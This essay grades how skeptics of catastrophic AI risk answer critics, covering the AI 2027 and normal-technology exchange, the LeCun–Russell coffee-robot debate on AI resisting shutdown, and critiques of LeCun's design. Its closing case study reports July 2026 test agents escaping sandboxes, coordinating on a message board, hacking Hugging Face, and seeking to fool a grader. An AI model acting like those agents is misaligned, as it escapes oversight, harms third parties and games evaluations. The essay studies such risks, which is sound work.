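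Etzioni asked 193 fellows when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

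His figures support the claim that most of these fellows did not expect superintelligence soon, but not his title, because he never asked whether superintelligence would be a threat. Three-quarters of the respondents expected it to arrive eventually, and someone who expects it in 2050 may worry about it a great deal. The figures also hardly conflict with the survey that Bostrom had run with Vincent Müller, later Cannon's co-author. The median respondent in that survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050, with superintelligence to follow within 30 years, so many of those respondents would also have chosen "more than 25 years".

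The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom used opinion surveys to discuss timing. His case for danger is about what a superintelligent system with badly chosen goals would do, and does not depend on the system arriving soon.

Dafoe and Russell's reply gets a 2 on the scale of uptake because it addresses the inference from "not soon" to "not a threat" on which Etzioni's article depends. Etzioni gets a 2 for his criticism of Bostrom's data on dates, but only a 1 on the danger itself, because he answered a question about harm with evidence about timing. AI Impacts later asked thousands of researchers about harm, with the results described earlier.

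### Replies to the refereed papers

Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon is also grade 2, because it addresses their charge that "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the standard argument. The published exchange seems to have stopped there, so there is no reply from Müller and Cannon to grade.

A direct reply to Thorstad of similar length is harder to find. He challenged his opponents to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since reported that the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every few months. But METR was not answering Thorstad, and he could fairly object that completing longer coding tasks is not the same as being more intelligent.

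### Two forecasts from April 2025

The longest exchange began with two works published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

In the scenario, AI systems take over the coding at a leading AI company and then the research. Each generation helps design a better one, and progress accelerates until the systems become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In the worst branch, the United States and China each rely on an AI system to defend against the other's, but the two systems make a deal with each other.

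In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on the long causal chain from new capabilities to changes in society. AI benefits or harms people when somebody deploys it, so companies and governments have many chances to intervene after a laboratory has developed it.

They illustrate the delay with two AI systems. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but this took more than two decades because the cars had to practise on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Some of the most valuable knowledge, for example in medicine or economic policy, also requires experiments on people, and societies probably will not let AI developers speed these up at will.

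Kapoor disagrees with *AI 2027* on two main points, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a podcast. He does not think current AI systems are on track to reach general intelligence, and he thinks even a capable system would gain power in the real world only through human and institutional choices.

### The reply from the AI 2027 side

In the summer of 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, answered the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims and quotes them at length, so readers can see what it is answering.

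One dispute is over how fast people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to consequential decisions such as medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing, where institutions mostly still use simple statistical tools. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis had missed two-thirds of cases. The reply argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. This is a good point about how AI spreads, but Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence was about handing decisions over to AI, and a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision.

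The AI Futures Project's more important answer is that its scenario needs only a few organisations to adopt AI quickly, chiefly AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using their own products and face little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, and the AI Futures Project objects that nobody can dismiss an arms race that way when much of the competition with China is military.

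On the limits to learning, the reply points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars may have needed two decades because current AI needs far more data than people do, and future AI may need less. A reader who broadly agreed with the article, and who had taught people to ride motorcycles, raised an objection in the comments. To turn right, a rider first has to push the handlebars the opposite way, and learners do this without being told. People may therefore learn fast partly because evolution gave them the right reflexes, which a more efficient learning algorithm would not supply.

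Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that human performance at both is already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit there, because human forecasters have improved a good deal since the 1980s, though it concedes in a footnote that forecasting may already have reached its limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a later critique by someone outside the exchange, argues that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. Whether or not that is right, critics can test predictions like these, unlike a worldview.

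The reply is strongest on "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero. They count catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, as speculative, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war also rely on judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that. If a lack of firm probabilities is a reason to set misalignment aside, it should also be a reason to set aside nuclear war and the erosion of trust.

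Here, however, the reply attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor a recommendation they had not made. It concedes that they "make no explicit recommendations" on the matter, then interprets them as suggesting that policymakers should not focus on speculative risks, and attacks that suggestion by comparing it to ignoring COVID-19 in early 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor had in fact recommended preparing for catastrophe by making society more resilient. This part of the reply is closer to grade 1. The rest is clearly grade 2, despite some insults to technology executives.

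The two sides also differ on how to keep AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely heavily on controls outside the AI model, just as email filters stop fraudulent messages without restricting who can write them. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts they would hold against much more capable AI. It compares the situation to that of a spy agency, which still has to worry about whether its own staff are spying for someone else even if its computer security is excellent.

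The reply criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for not committing to a date by which they expected AI to transform society. It also calls them "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", which proved fairly accurate.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded

In their guide, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they could have been more explicit that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also said they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. These are stated revisions, so they count as grade 3, although they concern only the presentation of the thesis.

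Narayanan and Kapoor gave a grade 2 answer on the main dispute. The AI Futures Project had complained that their essay treated self-improving AI, which is central to *AI 2027*, as something of a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their argument was meant to cover it, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie in the world where people use it, and the system cannot remove those limits by improving its own design.

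Narayanan and Kapoor also gave Kokotajlo credit for his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*, describing its predictions about the technology as "eerily accurate". They think its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and say that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast with one of them. Kokotajlo could cite the essay as evidence that he had been right about how fast AI would develop, while Narayanan and Kapoor could cite it as a good example of how poorly that predicts what AI does to society.

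### An article by both sides

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop attended by Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Over two days they looked for strong disagreements between the two camps about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher whose preprint disputed the prizewinning 2022 privacy paper, was also at the workshop. He brought together Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* author, and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them. The others rewrote it until each was satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

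Several of these bear directly on catastrophe:

- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
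- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test their systems during and after training, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and governments should watch for it.

Someone who considered catastrophic risk negligible could not have signed this list. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is coming but do not dismiss catastrophic risk, so their willingness to answer critics does not make people who dismiss it more credible.

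Both sides also accepted limits on their own theories. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if somebody develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The article defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI, and that it will keep spreading through the economy fairly gradually.

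This was quite a change for the AI Futures Project, which a few months earlier had attributed ChatGPT's rapid spread among doctors and lawyers to AI being "a profoundly abnormal technology". The new statement comes close to a grade 3, but it contains no explicit retraction.

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November, their forecasts had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. They reported the change openly and attributed it to events and a better forecasting model, so it is a good sign of how they treat evidence but does not count as accepting Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism.

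The authors all thought it "possible" that AI would outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They conceded little by agreeing to these statements, since almost any outcome would fit both. They also agreed on a firmer claim, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors said they only barely agreed with it.

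The main remaining disagreement was over what happens once AI systems can do AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that such systems will rapidly improve themselves and reach superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to run into bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as the need for data that AI can gather only by operating in the real world.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, will lead to superintelligence. But in an earlier post, quoted in a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved." Outsiders therefore know which development should weaken the case for AI as normal technology. The admission would be more useful with a number, since readers cannot tell whether RSI would make Narayanan and Kapoor slightly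 less sure or lead them to give up the view.

### How the two sides changed in 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated in February that progress on their quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they thought it was closer to 75%. At the 65% pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. Readers might want an independent assessment because the forecasters graded themselves, but they could do so only because they had published figures that could turn out wrong.

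In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) criticised their own forecasting method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had been using METR's measurements of coding tasks to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and they wrote that this approach has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task an AI system must be able to complete before it could replace the programmers, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend should accelerate. The update added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. The forecast timelines became slightly shorter. This is a grade 3 revision, and it concedes much of what a skeptic would say about extrapolating from the METR trend.

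During the year, Narayanan and Kapoor applied their view to new cases in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. In May they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, separates two arguments that readers had conflated. Their forecast of slow change in the job market depends on how long organisations take to adopt AI, while their argument about deliberate misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, since attackers can do harm before organisations adopt it.

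Skeptics who cite slow adoption against catastrophic risk in general are overextending the argument, because its best-known advocates say slow adoption does not protect anyone from an attacker. Against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on better defences. They argue that restricting access to dangerous AI would gain a few months at most, since rivals soon match the leading systems, and would require ever more intrusive controls on what companies and researchers can publish. Thompson had answered their view in some detail, and they described his disagreement before replying to it, so both sides get a 2.

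Their other work that year was more relevant to the dispute with *AI 2027*. In June they published *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, and in July Narayanan gave a keynote at ICML called *What will be left for us to work on?* *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* followed in August, with a subtitle describing early evidence from two case studies. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report two such case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished NeurIPS work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they concern the ability that recursive self-improvement would require.

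Narayanan was a guest on the New York Times's Ezra Klein Show on 9 October. The episode's title, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), matches a central claim of the 2025 essay, that what matters about AI is how far it lets people change the world around them, which is different from intelligence. In another interview that year, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk of Persuasion why he expects AI to transform society over decades rather than months. Neither interview was a written exchange with a safety researcher, so neither gets a grade.

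Kokotajlo's side moved sharply the other way in November, after METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. In a podcast later that month, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing such AI before 2029 at more than 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). A year earlier he had signed the statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so at least one of the eleven points of agreement no longer holds.

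Some people who take short forecasts seriously think this goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the general direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

Tadepalli makes a more basic objection. The METR report is about automating AI research, but people who expect slow progress mostly dispute the next step, from an AI system that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. They think that step requires data from other fields, which better AI researchers cannot produce by themselves. Tadepalli does not claim to know whether they are right, only that the report should not change their minds about that step. Narayanan, Kokotajlo and the others had been left with the same disagreement a year before.

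The report should still matter to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they said achieving recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they were wrong. Faster research inside Anthropic is some evidence that recursive self-improvement is getting closer, though the two failed case studies suggest it has not arrived. These findings are compatible, since AI could greatly speed up programming and still be poor at deciding what to investigate or judging whether a result is good.

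In the joint article, both sides said they were working together on metrics that would help tell the two futures apart in advance. A year later, they do not seem to have published any together. In April 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor introduced CRUX, a project with many authors that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks, but their newsletter's list of essays does not describe it as the promised collaboration. Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project adopted its own measures of programming speed and revenue.

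### Why some exchanges worked better

Etzioni and Russell were both distinguished computer scientists writing for the same magazine, but each side wrote separately and chose which points to answer. If they had agreed on the survey questions beforehand, Russell would surely have asked for one about danger, and the answers would have shown what the fellows thought about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors could each strike out any sentence in Carlini's draft that misrepresented them, so neither side could win by refuting a view the other did not hold. It probably helped that the two camps had already debated on podcasts and spent two days at CSET, where they found that they expected much the same things over the next few years. But people who draft together can always reach agreement by making a sentence vaguer, and this happened in some of the eleven points.

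Specific predictions limit that kind of vagueness. On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, who expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. Erdil gave a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that Kokotajlo considered more likely than not. After comparing numbers, they agreed that the gap was not huge and that even 20% was high enough to require a serious plan. They could not have made that comparison if Erdil had said only that the risk was speculative.

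## How prominent skeptics answer specific counterarguments

Joint articles like the one Carlini organised are rare. The best-known skeptics mostly answer critics in interviews, on stage or on social media, where nobody makes them address the objection and their answers are easy to miss. An assessor who searches carelessly can therefore grade a skeptic as ignoring an objection that he or she has answered.

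### Choosing the people and the counterarguments

Anyone who already believes that skeptics are evasive could confirm it in an afternoon by collecting their worst remarks. A fair procedure takes most of the choices away from the assessor:

1. Fix the list of people before reading their replies, using a rule both sides would accept. It might include everyone whom five large newspapers quoted against catastrophic risk in a given year.
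2. For each person, pick a published counterargument to a claim they have made repeatedly. It should be precise enough that a reader could recognise a reply to it.
3. Search for every reply, including talks, interviews and comments under other people's posts.
4. Grade the best reply and say where it appeared.

Grading each person's best reply avoids judging them by something they said on a bad day. Silence on social media means very little, because someone with a million followers may get hundreds of objections a day and read none of them. A reasoned rejection earns a 2, so disagreement does not count as a failure.

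Low grades are less certain than high ones, and every 0 below is provisional. One document can establish a 2 or a 3, but a 0 is a claim about everything the person has said, so one overlooked podcast can overturn it.

Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Gary Marcus are obvious starting points because commentators cite them so often. But they aren't a representative sample, so we can't use their grades to estimate how often skeptics in general answer their critics.

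### LeCun and the robot that fetches coffee

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He was chief AI scientist at Facebook when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) for Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They said natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through that process, so it will have only the goals we give it. They dismissed the idea of an accidental takeover, but they expected people to use AI as a weapon and even imagined armies of superintelligent robots fighting a world war under human command.

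LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others challenged him in the comments. A LessWrong user later copied the exchange to the forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and gain power, because doing so helps it achieve that goal.

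Russell made the point with a toy problem. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a probability *p* that a person will switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables that person. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The best plan is therefore to press the button and fetch the coffee, however small *p* is, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or any wish for power.

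Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If someone stops the robot with probability *q* when it presses the button, the expected reward falls to 1 − *q*, and the robot should press only if *q* is smaller than *p*. LeCun's main reply, which has a similar effect, was to add safeguard terms to the objective, so that harming a person reduces the robot's reward by *h*. The robot then doesn't press the button if *h* is larger than *p*. LeCun thought Russell's scenario required designers who could build a superintelligent machine but were foolish enough to omit such terms, which he compared to building cars without brakes.

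All three can be right about the arithmetic. Russell's example answers the article well by showing that dangerous behaviour does not require a dangerous drive. The replies show that the behaviour isn't inevitable. The debaters said little about how often *q* and *h* would be large enough in the real world. A safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout complained that they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy.

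LeCun had four more replies:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself.
- People could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour, just as laws do for humans.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
- A machine built only to neutralise a rogue AI would always beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

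The reply about delivering the coffee does not work for goals that are never finished. Another commenter, Elliot Olds, had already given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

The best part of the exchange was about correcting objectives later. Russell said that companies already build machines with the wrong objectives, such as social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought it proved his own point, because the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

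By the end, LeCun thought they perhaps agreed that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that had a bad objective, was powerful enough to threaten humanity, and could not be corrected.

### What LeCun left unanswered in 2019

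Bengio raised that risk, suggesting that a future AI might be clever enough to foil our attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that we could build equally powerful AI to set the objective, much as one neural network judges the output of another in some image generators. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased and that training a system against a fixed judge doesn't work well, and LeCun did not return to the point.

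LeCun also did not answer Russell's example of climate change. LeCun had said that people would have to design an existential threat deliberately, and Russell pointed out that nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity. In the last comment of the exchange, Bengio argued that as machines grow more powerful, mistakes in their objectives do more harm and leave less time to react. His argument matters to LeCun's position because the Facebook example is reassuring only if people always have several years to notice a mistake.

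LeCun still gets a 2 on self-preservation. He wrote nine comments in reply, and his safeguards argument addresses Russell's point. He also answered despite some provocation, since Russell had earlier told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false". An assessor who quoted only LeCun's remark that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" would grade him much lower than he deserves.

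### LeCun's built-in guardrails

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes what the safeguards might look like. It sketches an AI with a module called the intrinsic cost, which scores the machine's discomfort in each situation. The machine plans its actions to keep this discomfort low over the long run. Designers would build basic drives into the module, such as avoiding damage, keeping the battery charged, seeking new experiences, enjoying human company and disliking human pain.

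LeCun wants neither learning nor outside interference to alter the module, so that the machine doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with his emphasis in 2019 on updating objectives. Another part of the design, the critic, does learn, but only to predict the fixed module's scores. Engineers could presumably correct the module in the next version of the machine, but that wouldn't help much if the current version is dangerous.

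In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that several of the design's drives would work against human control. A machine that dislikes running out of power has a reason to secure its own electricity supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. A curious machine has a reason to escape people who give it nothing interesting to do. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives.

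LeCun describes the friendly drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. He supposes that raters score video clips for how happy the people in them look and how much those people praise the machine. Engineers then train a neural network on the ratings and freeze it inside the module. A machine guided by this network might give people a constant supply of heroin, since they would look happy and keep thanking it. It might also find strange images that the network scores as extremely joyful even though they show no happy people.

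Both failures arise because the machine searches for whatever scores best, and so is likely to find situations unlike any the human raters saw. The critic could make similar mistakes when it predicts the scores of unfamiliar plans. Bengio had warned about a related problem with fixed judges four years earlier.

A commenter replied that the module would receive the machine's internal summary of a situation, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the frozen network harder to fool, but said it would also make the ratings harder to produce, because people would have to interpret the machine's internal concepts. In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, another forum user suggested changes to the design. LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes, so he gets a provisional 0 on this counterargument.

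LeCun came closest to answering in a 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian outlet, a month after Byrnes's post. He said that asking now how to make AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. He expected progress to be gradual, so engineers could start with systems less intelligent than people and test them in isolation. If they couldn't make more powerful systems safe, they wouldn't build them, just as governments gave up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets.

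This is a reasonable defence of leaving the details until later, but it assumes that failures in weak systems will show how strong ones will fail. Byrnes compares LeCun's project to creating a new intelligent species, and thinks anyone attempting that should first work out how to make the species care about people.

LeCun said in the interview that his team had not built his "potential solution" and didn't know whether it worked. A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." The first statement does not justify the second. He was still calling AI takeover science fiction in October 2026, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

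### Mitchell on machines that know what we mean

Mitchell debated Russell on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. The Computing Community Consortium reports that Russell illustrated his worry about machines that do exactly what we ask with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold also applied to his food. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell replied that a machine that couldn't understand what we meant by incomplete instructions would not deserve to be called truly intelligent. Her reply answers Russell's argument directly, so it gets a 2.

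The obvious reply is that a machine could understand what we want and not care. To explain this, Byrnes divides common sense in *Munk AI debate* (2023) into knowledge of how things are (mice are smaller than elephants) and knowledge of how to behave (it is bad to murder a friend and take his belongings). A sociopath may know the rule about murder without being motivated by it. Mitchell could respond that a machine like this isn't truly intelligent, but it would be no less dangerous.

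Byrnes was responding to the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, where Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, argued against LeCun and Mitchell that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Mitchell repeated her claim that a superintelligent AI would not misunderstand our goals. A commenter on von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (2023) thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed the chance to reply that such an AI might understand our goals and not care about them. If so, Mitchell can't be blamed for not answering that objection during the debate.

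Mitchell denies the rejoinder in her remark about human values in the 2024 interview, but she gives no reason in the passage that Swoboda and colleagues quote. Her score of 0 here is provisional, because she has written a good deal about AI and may well have given a fuller answer elsewhere.

The debate's result is a poor guide to who had the better arguments. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. Support fell to 64%, which counted as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, but von Wendt points out that nobody knows how many people voted the second time. The three-point drop could easily be due to differences in who replied.

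LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other's reasons for calm. By Byrnes's account, LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive within five to 20 years, perhaps through his own research, and that engineers would make it safe. Mitchell thought his research programme would fail and that dangerous AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future. If she was wrong about the timing, her side had to rely on LeCun's safeguards, which had not been built. LeCun put the risk as low as that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark estimated at one in 100 million, while Mitchell declined to give a number.

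The side arguing for the motion had weaknesses too. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, in a commentary for the podcast MLST, found much of its case speculative and said Tegmark had not given a credible mechanism for extinction. Byrnes, who supports the motion, complains that Bengio nearly conceded that AI is worrying only if it arrives within 20 years. A more distant threat can still be existential, as an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2123 would be.

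### Ng, Mars and an open question

In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and skeptics have repeated the comparison ever since. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a published reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and universities are already spending heavily on making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without working out what they would breathe.

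In his June 2023 newsletter, *Existential Risk?*, Ng responded to a one-sentence statement, signed by Hinton and Bengio, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Without mentioning Mars, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. He then cited other critics, who said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that most AI researchers do not share the fear, and that new technologies always cause panic. None of this concerns what a powerful AI would do, so it would get a 1 as an answer to an argument for catastrophe, but the statement contained no argument for him to answer.

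Ng also said he had a duty to keep an open mind, asked readers whom he should speak to, and promised to report what he learned. That month he published recorded conversations with Bengio and Hinton. He and Hinton agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have on warming. Few skeptics have looked for criticism so openly. The conversations don't get a grade because listening to an objection isn't the same as answering it. Ng gets a provisional 0 on the Mars comparison because he seems to have dropped it without comment.

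### Marcus and doubts about language models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable and will not lead to general intelligence by themselves, so people who want to dismiss catastrophic risk like to quote him. But Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and argued that AI need not be superintelligent to be dangerous. Unreliable systems can do a lot of harm if people give them enough power or use them maliciously.

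Byrnes agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years above 10%. He doubts that anyone can be 99% sure that every other line of AI research will fail for the next 30 years.

### The grades and the best defences

| Skeptic | Counterargument | Grade | Evidence | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A machine can resist being switched off without a survival instinct | 2 | Nine comments in 2019, proposing safeguards and correctable objectives | He answered at length and need not repeat himself |
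| LeCun | The drives in his 2022 design could make a machine dangerous | 0, provisional | No apparent reply to Byrnes | The design is a sketch, and the criticism appeared on a forum he may not read |
| Mitchell | A machine may pursue a badly stated goal literally | 2 | Her 2021 reply that an intelligent machine would know what we meant | She answered Russell directly |
| Mitchell | A machine may know what we mean and not care | 0, provisional | A denial in 2024, without a stated reason | Short interviews leave little room for argument |
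| Ng | Unlike settling Mars, building powerful AI is already under way | 0, provisional | His 2023 newsletter does not mention the comparison | It was a passing remark, and he later sought out critics |
| Marcus | None chosen | None | He takes the risk seriously | Not needed |

Limited time is a good excuse for most of these silences, and much of what LeCun receives presumably repeats arguments he has heard many times. If someone raises the coffee robot argument again, he can point to what he wrote in 2019. But he can't answer Byrnes that way, because Byrnes's objection concerns a design LeCun published in 2022.

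LeCun posted his 2022 paper on a public review site to get comments. If critics posted a few paragraphs there objecting to the guardrails, his silence would be more informative, because it would be harder to excuse him for not having noticed the objection.

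## A worked case: reactions to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People can keep arguing about whether anything like the hypothetical coffee robot will exist, but this attack happened, and both skeptics and safety researchers had to explain it.

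### What happened

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898. The agents bypassed the controls, exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

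OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent had instructions to use one specified weakness in a target program, with a warning that other approaches would fail. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but still joined it.

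They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their records and reject answers they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

These findings are preliminary. The researchers had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

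### What each side had expected

*AI 2027* had described something like this more than a year earlier. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* summarises the argument, early language models seemed to have no goals because they only imitated text. Companies would then train them to complete long tasks, which would give them goals based on success, and they would pursue those goals in ways nobody intended.

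Skeptics had a vaguer expectation, that software has holes and companies neglect precautions. Almost any computer accident would fit this, so the attack does little to support it. LeCun had also made a more specific claim in TIME's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*, that language models can't plan anything they haven't been trained on. The attack seems to conflict with that claim, though he could reply that OpenAI had trained these models on similar work.

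### Readings that blame the engineering

On 1 October LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the attack and similar incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he called them "totally preventable" and said many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. In his view, the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed.

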